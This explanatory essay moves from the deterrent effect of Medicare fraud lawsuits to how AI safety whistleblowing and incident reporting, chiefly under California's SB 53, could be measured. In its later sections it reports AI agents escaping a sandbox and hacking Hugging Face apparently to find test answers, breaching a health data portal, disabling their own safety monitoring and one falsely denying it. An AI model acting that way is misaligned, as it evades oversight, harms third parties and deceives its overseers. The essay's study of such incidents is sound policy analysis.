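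After the suits, the share of emergency patients whom the hospitals admitted fell by 3.6 percentage points, from about 37% to 33%. According to Leder-Luis's 2026 presentation, Medicare spent $380 less on each patient over the next 90 days. Deaths within 30 days fell slightly, and return visits to the emergency department rose by 3.4%. Leder-Luis attributes the extra visits to the drop in admissions, because patients can't return to the emergency department while they are in the hospital.

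The savings came to $1.3 billion over five years, or about $2.70 per dollar of settlement. That is well below the $7.09 in the earlier study of similar allegations, but it comes from more hospitals and a more direct measure of the disputed behavior. It is also more convincing than the outlier result, because a new Medicare rule for all hospitals would have affected the comparison hospitals too. The estimate could still be wrong if something else happened only to the accused hospitals. For example, auditors might have been more likely to examine them because they admitted so many patients.

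### Large firms and small ones

In a presentation, Leder-Luis attributes the difference between these results to firm size. A hospital chain has buildings, equipment and a legitimate business to protect, so it can pay a large settlement and has good reason to avoid another. An ambulance company may own little more than an ambulance. Leder-Luis concludes that civil suits and whistleblowing work well against large firms, while rules that stop payment in advance work better against frauds by many small ones. At the time, Leder-Luis was on leave from Boston University to help run a White House task force on fraud, which was using such rules against small hospice and equipment companies. Leder-Luis said the presentation did not represent the task force's positions.

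The explanation fits the hospital and ambulance results, and it follows from the basic theory of deterrence, since a penalty that nobody can collect shouldn't deter anyone. But the ambulance companies also had a much lower chance of getting caught, and a stronger effort to catch them might have made civil suits more effective. Size and the ability to pay may be necessary for a civil suit to deter fraud, but they don't seem to be enough, since Allergan was a large firm that paid $600 million and Medicare's spending on Botox did not fall.

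Research on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, also gives reason for caution. *Should We Do More To Police Medicaid Fraud?* (2019) found that investigations, convictions and recoveries rose substantially when states spent more on their fraud investigators, but hospitals did not substantially change how they treated the conditions most prone to fraud. This doesn't directly contradict the Medicare studies, because it concerns state investigators rather than whistleblowers. But it is still relevant, because hospitals are the kind of firm that Leder-Luis expects to respond to enforcement.

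A better test would hold the type of fraud constant. The kyphoplasty suits, for example, involved about 140 hospitals accused of much the same fraud. If firm size explains the results, large, wealthy hospitals should have cut their inpatient stays more than small ones close to bankruptcy. Medicare claims already record those stays, so a researcher could check this without waiting for another lawsuit.

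## Measuring AI safety reporting before harm occurs

When a hospital stops billing Medicare for unnecessary stays, the change shows up in claims data, but a successful warning about an AI system may leave no such trace. Employees at AI companies often report prospective harm, which a practice could cause but has not yet caused. An engineer might report that the company has switched off a new model's monitoring software, or that managers plan to release the model before the company finishes testing whether it can help people build biological weapons. If the company fixes the problem and no harm follows, that doesn't show that the report prevented harm, because none might have occurred anyway.

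### What is left to measure

Before harm occurs, there is often no money to recover because nobody has lost any. A regulator may be able to fine the company, but the size of the fine is a poor measure of the danger. California's main AI safety law caps fines at $1 million per violation, regardless of how many people the violation put at risk.

The benefit of a good report is the fall in expected harm:

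expected harm prevented = (p₀ − p₁) × H

On average, a report prevents (p₀ − p₁)H of harm, where p₀ is the probability of an accident if nobody reports the problem, p₁ is the probability after the company responds, and H is the harm the accident would do. For example, a report that lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500 prevents an average of $8 million of harm. But there was a 99% chance of no accident even without the report, so an evaluator who sees no accident learns almost nothing about the report's effect. Nobody can observe p₀ or p₁ either.

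An evaluator can still check the steps that should lower the risk: whether people who knew about the problem reported it, whether someone competent investigated it, and whether the company then made a change that worked.

### How little an absence of disasters proves

Suppose a country introduces protections for AI whistleblowers and has no AI disaster in the next five years. If the chance of a disaster is p each year, the chance of five quiet years in a row is (1 − p)⁵. The highest risk compatible with this record at 95% confidence is the one that would produce five quiet years only 5% of the time:

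(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

The yearly risk could therefore be as high as 45%. A longer record narrows the range slowly:

| Years without a disaster | Highest compatible yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Counting several companies separately doesn't help much. If five companies each go five years without a disaster, and all have the same independent risk, the upper limit on each company's risk falls to 11% a year. But the chance that at least one has a disaster in a given year could still be as high as 45%.

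Telling whether the protections made a difference is even harder. If they cut the yearly risk from 4% to 2%, the chance of five quiet years would rise only from 82% to 90%. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, but AI companies replace their models every few months, and quiet years with weaker models are poor evidence about stronger ones.

### Near misses in aviation and allegations at nuclear plants

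Regulators in other dangerous industries learn from near misses, events that could have done serious harm but didn't. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

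Partly because of the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licenses. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days. Analysts read the reports for hazards, such as a confusing chart, and alert whoever can fix them.

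One detailed report can reveal a hazard, but the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. The system receives roughly 100,000 a year, and its operators warn researchers not to use them to estimate how common a problem is. If 50 pilots report the same error, it happened at least 50 times but may have happened 5,000 times. The waiver also affects who reports, because a pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake has more to gain from reporting it than one whose mistake nobody saw.

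The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees US nuclear plants, also collects allegations, its term for unproven claims, often from workers, that something at a plant is unsafe or improper. NRC staff assess each one and look at patterns by site, since a cluster may mean workers no longer trust their managers to deal with problems. In March 2016, for example, the NRC wrote to the owner of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee that operators there did not feel free to raise safety concerns.

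As with company hotlines, an absence of allegations can be a good or bad sign, but the NRC can send inspectors to find out which. Inspectors can check claims against decades of engineering standards, whereas researchers still disagree about how to tell whether an AI model is safe.

### What California's law will record

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to "frontier developers," companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and has stricter rules for those with revenues above $500 million. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policies and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

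The text, which is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), creates four kinds of record that matter here:

| Record | Who receives it | What the state or company must do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Summarize those it has reviewed each year, without names |
| Large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally | The same office | Keep them confidential |
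| Reports from "covered employees," who handle the risk of critical incidents | The state attorney general, among others | Summarize those the attorney general has reviewed each year, without names |
| Anonymous internal reports at large developers | The company | Update the employee monthly and tell directors quarterly |

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The first yearly summaries are due to the legislature and the governor on January 1, 2027. The underlying reports are exempt from California's public records law.

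The summaries will contain little about harm that has yet to occur, because three of the four kinds of critical incident require actual harm. Stealing or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if somebody is hurt or killed, and so does losing control of a model. The third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk," which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only the fourth kind can occur before anyone is harmed. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior."

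California officials said a serious near miss in July 2026 did not meet the state AI law's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, KQED reports in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It had turned off their usual safety filters and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

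KQED attributes the gap partly to the exception for evaluations. That reading is debatable, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But even if the exception did not apply, nobody appears to have been hurt, and someone would have had to show deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. California's first summary could therefore list no critical incidents despite what happened at Hugging Face.

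The attorney general's summary should contain more about prospective harm, since covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" before anyone is hurt. However, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear whether coverage extends to everyone who works on information security or only to a small safety team. The law excludes contractors, though AI companies often hire them to test models. An employee must also judge whether a danger could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which is hard when the technology is new. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible.

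Employees who are not covered can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but the yearly summary does not have to include their reports. The summary also leaves out reports that stay inside the company. If California accepts a federal reporting rule as a substitute, developers could follow that rule without reporting incidents to the state, so the state's count might fall even if incidents became more common.

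California's AI safety rules may soon change. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model. The recommendations are not law, but governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026). A broader definition of an incident would make the count more useful, but it could not be compared with earlier years unless officials published it under both definitions.

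### The European channel and the federal bill

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. They can report anonymously and still answer questions through a secure inbox, which should make anonymous reports easier to verify.

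Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission as saying that legal protection against retaliation would apply to these reports from August 2, 2026. If the AI Office published monthly figures, researchers could see whether reports rose after that date. But the AI Act set the same start date for the Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models, so an increase could come from the protection or from employees who now expected the office to act.

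The EU's whistleblower directive requires member states to send the Commission yearly numbers of reports, investigations and outcomes if they have them centrally. This duty does not cover the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission also has a separate complaints channel that is not anonymous, so any published figures should list insiders' reports separately from complaints.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the main US federal proposal on AI whistleblowers, would ban retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. Six senators from both parties introduced it on May 15, 2025. In June 2026 the unofficial tracker wtfvote.us still listed its referral to a Senate committee as the latest action. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

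For now, reports about AI safety can go to several agencies. AIWI, an organization that supports AI insiders, notes that US employees may qualify for protection if they report to the SEC. The SEC would count such a report in the same totals as reports of accounting fraud. Adding up the totals from California, Brussels and the SEC could also count one warning three times.

### How long a warning takes to have an effect

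Speed is useful to measure because a warning has to arrive before the harm does. An evaluator should separate three intervals: from the start of the problem until someone in the company knows about it, from then until the right person hears about it, and from then until someone corrects it. A long first interval means the company needs better monitoring. A long second interval suggests that people are afraid to report or don't know how, and a long third suggests that managers are not acting.

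Public accounts rarely give enough dates to separate slow detection from slow reporting. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). That delay could mean that OpenAI's monitoring missed the breach until September, or that an employee noticed it in June and the company was slow to notify the government.

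Hugging Face, by contrast, discovered the breach of its systems first and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. A company's response can therefore look quick if response time is measured from when the company learns of an incident, even if outsiders have known for longer.

SB 53's internal channels should produce many of the dates needed, because large developers have to give the employee who reported a concern monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. The state's incident form has to include the date of the incident, but the law doesn't require the date when an employee first noticed the problem. Officials could add fields for that date and for whether anyone had warned about the problem before the incident.

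Companies could manipulate this measure by claiming they learned of a problem later than they did, or by telling staff not to put concerns in writing. They could also leave out unfinished cases. Suppose a company receives ten reports, fixes six of the problems in about ten days each and leaves the other four open for more than 100 days. The average for completed cases is about ten days, which looks excellent. It would be more honest to report that the company fixed 60% of the problems within 30 days and to list the age of every open case.

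### Whether the reports are right

The usual measure of report quality is the substantiation rate, the share of reports that an investigation confirms. For AI safety, an investigator should decide separately whether the facts are right and whether they amount to a danger. An engineer may report that the company skipped a test, and a manager may agree that it did but think the test didn't matter. If the manager's view prevails, the company might record the report as unsubstantiated, even though the engineer had the facts right.

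A simple rate also treats a missing signature the same as a disabled shutdown switch. Suppose a company receives 16 minor reports and confirms 12, and receives four serious ones and confirms one. The overall rate is 13 out of 20, or 65%. If each serious report counts ten times as much as a minor one, the rate falls to 39%:

(12 × 1 + 1 × 10) ÷ (16 × 1 + 4 × 10) = 22 ÷ 56 ≈ 39%

The factor of ten is arbitrary, so the company should also publish separate results for minor and serious reports. Someone outside the team that built the model should rate each report's severity before anyone knows the result. Otherwise, managers could raise the weighted rate by downgrading serious reports they don't want to confirm.

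Reasonable people will still disagree about some reports. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that had raised cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. Other disputes are about values, as when an employee thinks the company is developing AI too quickly for anyone to make it safe. An investigator can't confirm that the way they could confirm that a test was missing.

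It would help to have two reviewers rate each report independently and to publish how often they agree. Reports they disagree on could go into a "disputed" category. This would stop companies from labeling every unpopular opinion as false and employees' supporters from treating every sincere worry as proof of danger.

A very high substantiation rate isn't necessarily good. If employees report only what they can prove, the company will miss early warnings. When the harm hasn't happened yet, it may be worth investigating ten reports to find one serious problem.

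### What changes after a report

A report about harm that has not yet happened can succeed by leading a developer to delay a release, add a safeguard or stop a dangerous test. These changes leave records even when no accident occurs. The same week OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, it said it had paused a different unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) announced that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

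We can't credit a whistleblower with a change to a company's release plans or safeguards without knowing who found the problem and who had raised it before. An evaluator would need the release plans and safeguard settings from before the report, so that managers couldn't describe a change they had already planned as a response to it. The evaluator would also need to know what happened to reports that led to no change.

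A company could easily inflate its number of changes by responding to every report with a new warning label, then claim that it acted 100% of the time. Testing the safeguard before and after a fix is more informative. If testers get a model to evade its monitor in 30 of 100 attempts before the fix and in 6 of 100 afterwards, the fix probably worked against those kinds of attack. These results still don't measure the risk of disaster, because real attackers or future models may use methods that the testers didn't try.

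An employee may raise a reasonable worry that careful testing then rules out, in which case the right response is to change nothing. Companies should therefore count "tested and found safe" as a proper outcome and publish the evidence where they can. Otherwise, staff will learn that only alarming results count.

### What happens to people who report

A company can handle reports quickly and still punish the people who make them. To measure retaliation, an evaluator could follow employees for a year or two after they report and compare their dismissals, pay and promotions with those of similar colleagues who did not report. Similar reasoning applies in court under SB 53. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

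AI safety teams are often too small for a precise comparison. Suppose ten employees report problems and two of them leave within a year, at a company where 12% of staff leave each year. Even if reporting made no difference, there would be about a one-in-three chance that two or more of the ten would leave. An evaluator could combine data from several years or companies, but would also have to read the individual cases.

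Counting official complaints will miss much of the retaliation. Managers can exclude someone from important projects without firing them, or wait to retaliate until the follow-up period ends. Employees who settle may have to stay silent about the retaliation. The official penalty is also too small to deter much. LawAI notes that California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, while the other penalties in SB 53 go up to $1 million. Lawsuits by employees may be a stronger deterrent.

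If reports are truly anonymous, nobody can track what later happens to the people who made them. The channel's operators could invite them to answer a few questions later through the same secure inbox, although those who suffered most might not reply.

### Surveys and trial reports at small companies

A survey can reach people who never reported anything. It could ask whether employees saw a serious safety problem in the past year, whether anyone reported it and, if not, what stopped them. Hard garbling, in which the survey system changes some "no" answers to "yes," would protect people who admit they kept quiet.

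With a small staff, this protection makes changes hard to see. Suppose a company has 40 safety employees and the system chooses eight of them in advance to record as "yes" whatever they answer. If the records contain ten "yes" answers, at least two must be real. But some of the eight chosen employees might also have said "yes," so the true number could be anywhere from two to ten. A drop from four silent witnesses to two could easily go unnoticed. Outside researchers could make such changes easier to detect by combining results from several companies, which would also make it harder to identify anyone.

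A company could influence the results by holding the survey just after a training session, leaving out contractors or asking only about rare catastrophes. An outsider should therefore choose the questions, the dates and the people surveyed. The survey should also include people who left during the year, since some may have left because nobody listened to them.

Trial reports test the reporting channels instead of the employees. As with company hotlines, testers could send realistic messages to see whether anyone receives them and replies. Under SB 53, an employee who reports a danger internally should get an update every month, which gives testers a clear standard for internal channels. Testers could also check whether the person who answers knows enough about AI to ask sensible questions. LawAI says the state's emergency office and attorney general will need expertise to evaluate the reports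 they receive.

A more demanding trial would plant a harmless fault, such as a disabled monitor in a test environment, and count how many employees notice and report it. The testers would know how many faults there were, which is almost never true of real problems. But planted faults are usually simpler than real ones, and companies could learn to recognize them. Too many trials would also waste experts' time and make staff wonder whether each alarm is real, so the testers should reveal every trial soon after it ends.

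### Problems that someone else found

An evaluator can estimate how much the reporting channels miss by taking problems that other people found independently and counting the ones that insiders had already reported. Inspectors used this method with hospitals' incident reports.

Suppose outside evaluators find 20 serious problems at an AI company. The company's records show that employees had reported six of them before the evaluators arrived. The estimated reporting rate is:

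6 ÷ 20 = 30%

With only 20 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the share that employees reported runs from about 12% to 54%. If they had reported 60 out of 200 problems, the estimate would still be 30%, but the interval would narrow to about 24–37%.

A small set of problems also makes it hard to tell whether reporting has improved. Suppose evaluators find 20 problems the next year, and employees had already reported 10 of them. The reporting rate has risen from 30% to 50%, but a difference this large would arise by chance about a third of the time even if employees were no more willing to report. A fall from 50% to 30% would be equally weak evidence that they had become less willing.

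The result covers only problems that the evaluators can find. Suppose there are 100 serious problems, but no existing test can detect 50 of them. If insiders report 30% of the other 50, the evaluators will estimate a reporting rate of 30%, even though the true rate is 15%. Shared blind spots are likely in AI safety because employees and evaluators often have similar training, use the same tests and read the same research. Capture-recapture would also miss the problems that no test can detect.

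A company could raise its match rate by encouraging employees to file vague warnings about everything. If someone has written "the monitoring may be inadequate," almost any later failure will seem to match. The evaluator should accept a match only if the earlier report named the same weakness in enough detail for someone to fix it. Two people should judge the matches without knowing whether the company would prefer a high or low rate.

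### Using the incidents and evaluators of 2026

A first check could use the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026. For each one, the company could say whether any employee had reported the weakness beforehand, when they did so and what happened next. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and Anthropic's October report on unintended actions would add more.

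This would be valuable as a set of case studies, but an average across the cases would be misleading. The companies chose what to look for and what to publish. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases date from May or June, which could reflect a bad period for its models, heavier use of agents or a closer review of those months. An employee's report might also have led the company to discover an incident, which would then count as one that an insider had reported even though nobody found it independently.

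GovAI writes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators and the companies that rogue agents breached. Whistleblowers are missing from that list, but an employee may have pushed a company to disclose an incident under its own name.

One of OpenAI's October disclosures shows why the matching would need care. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. An employee who had warned about deceptive models might claim to have predicted the incident, while a manager might say it wasn't deception. Whether such a case counts as a critical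 incident under SB 53 could depend on how the same disagreement is resolved.

Evaluators who work inside the companies could supply a better set of problems. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to employees' access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

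Evaluators who spend time with the safety team will hear about its worries and tend to find the same problems, which will make the estimated reporting rate too high. To avoid this, as with audits, some evaluators should test a random sample of systems without seeing employees' reports, and lock their findings before anyone compares the two lists. Evaluators should also record where each lead came from, since a problem that an employee pointed out is not an independent discovery.

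METR works at both companies, which makes their results easier to compare, but problems it tends to miss could go undetected at both. The organizations at OpenAI each work within an agreed scope, so a company could improve its apparent rate by keeping its weakest systems out of scope. The evaluators should therefore publish what they were allowed to examine along with what they found.

California may eventually have more independent evidence. In September 2026 it passed two laws that create standards for AI verification organizations and a registry of auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But the registry isn't due until 2029, and the audits cover the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a company follows its own safety plan could miss dangers the plan doesn't cover.

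Confidentiality makes it harder to compare incident and employee reports with audit findings, because an evaluator's list of weaknesses might help attackers and a detailed employee report might reveal who wrote it. But SB 53 already lets the attorney general and the emergency office share these reports with other state agencies, so one of those agencies could match them with audit findings and publish only the totals.

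Removing names may not hide who made a report when there are so few companies. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large enough for the stricter rules. If a yearly summary mentioned one report from an employee at a large developer, readers could have guessed the company and managers might have guessed the person. The state could combine several years or publish wide ranges, but the figures would come later and be less precise.

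### The case for simple public counts

Most of these measures require judgment, time and access to private records. Counting incidents or reports takes much less work, and a count is harder to manipulate than a score that depends on severity ratings. Journalists and legislators can also use it as a starting point. If a company with thousands of employees says that nobody raised a safety concern all year, someone should ask whether its reporting channel works.

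A count of confirmed incidents also sets a minimum for the true number. In July 2026, the first confirmed case of an AI model breaking into another company by itself showed that this can happen, though one case can't show how often it does. When companies disclose incidents under their own names, readers can see which companies have disclosed none. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, which raised the question of what other developers had seen.

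The number of reported incidents is misleading when treated as a safety score. Suppose California lists three critical incidents in one year and six in the next. Even if the underlying rate stayed the same, chance alone would put at least six of the nine in the second year about a quarter of the time. The rise could also come from more use of AI agents, better monitoring or a broader definition of an incident. Ranking companies by their number of incidents would put the most candid ones at the bottom and encourage their competitors to disclose less.

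Agencies could reduce these problems by defining each number they publish and giving separate totals for developers, employees and the public. They could also publish how many reports were received, investigated, confirmed and still open, and estimate how much companies used their models that year. None of this requires naming an employee or describing a weakness that attackers could use.
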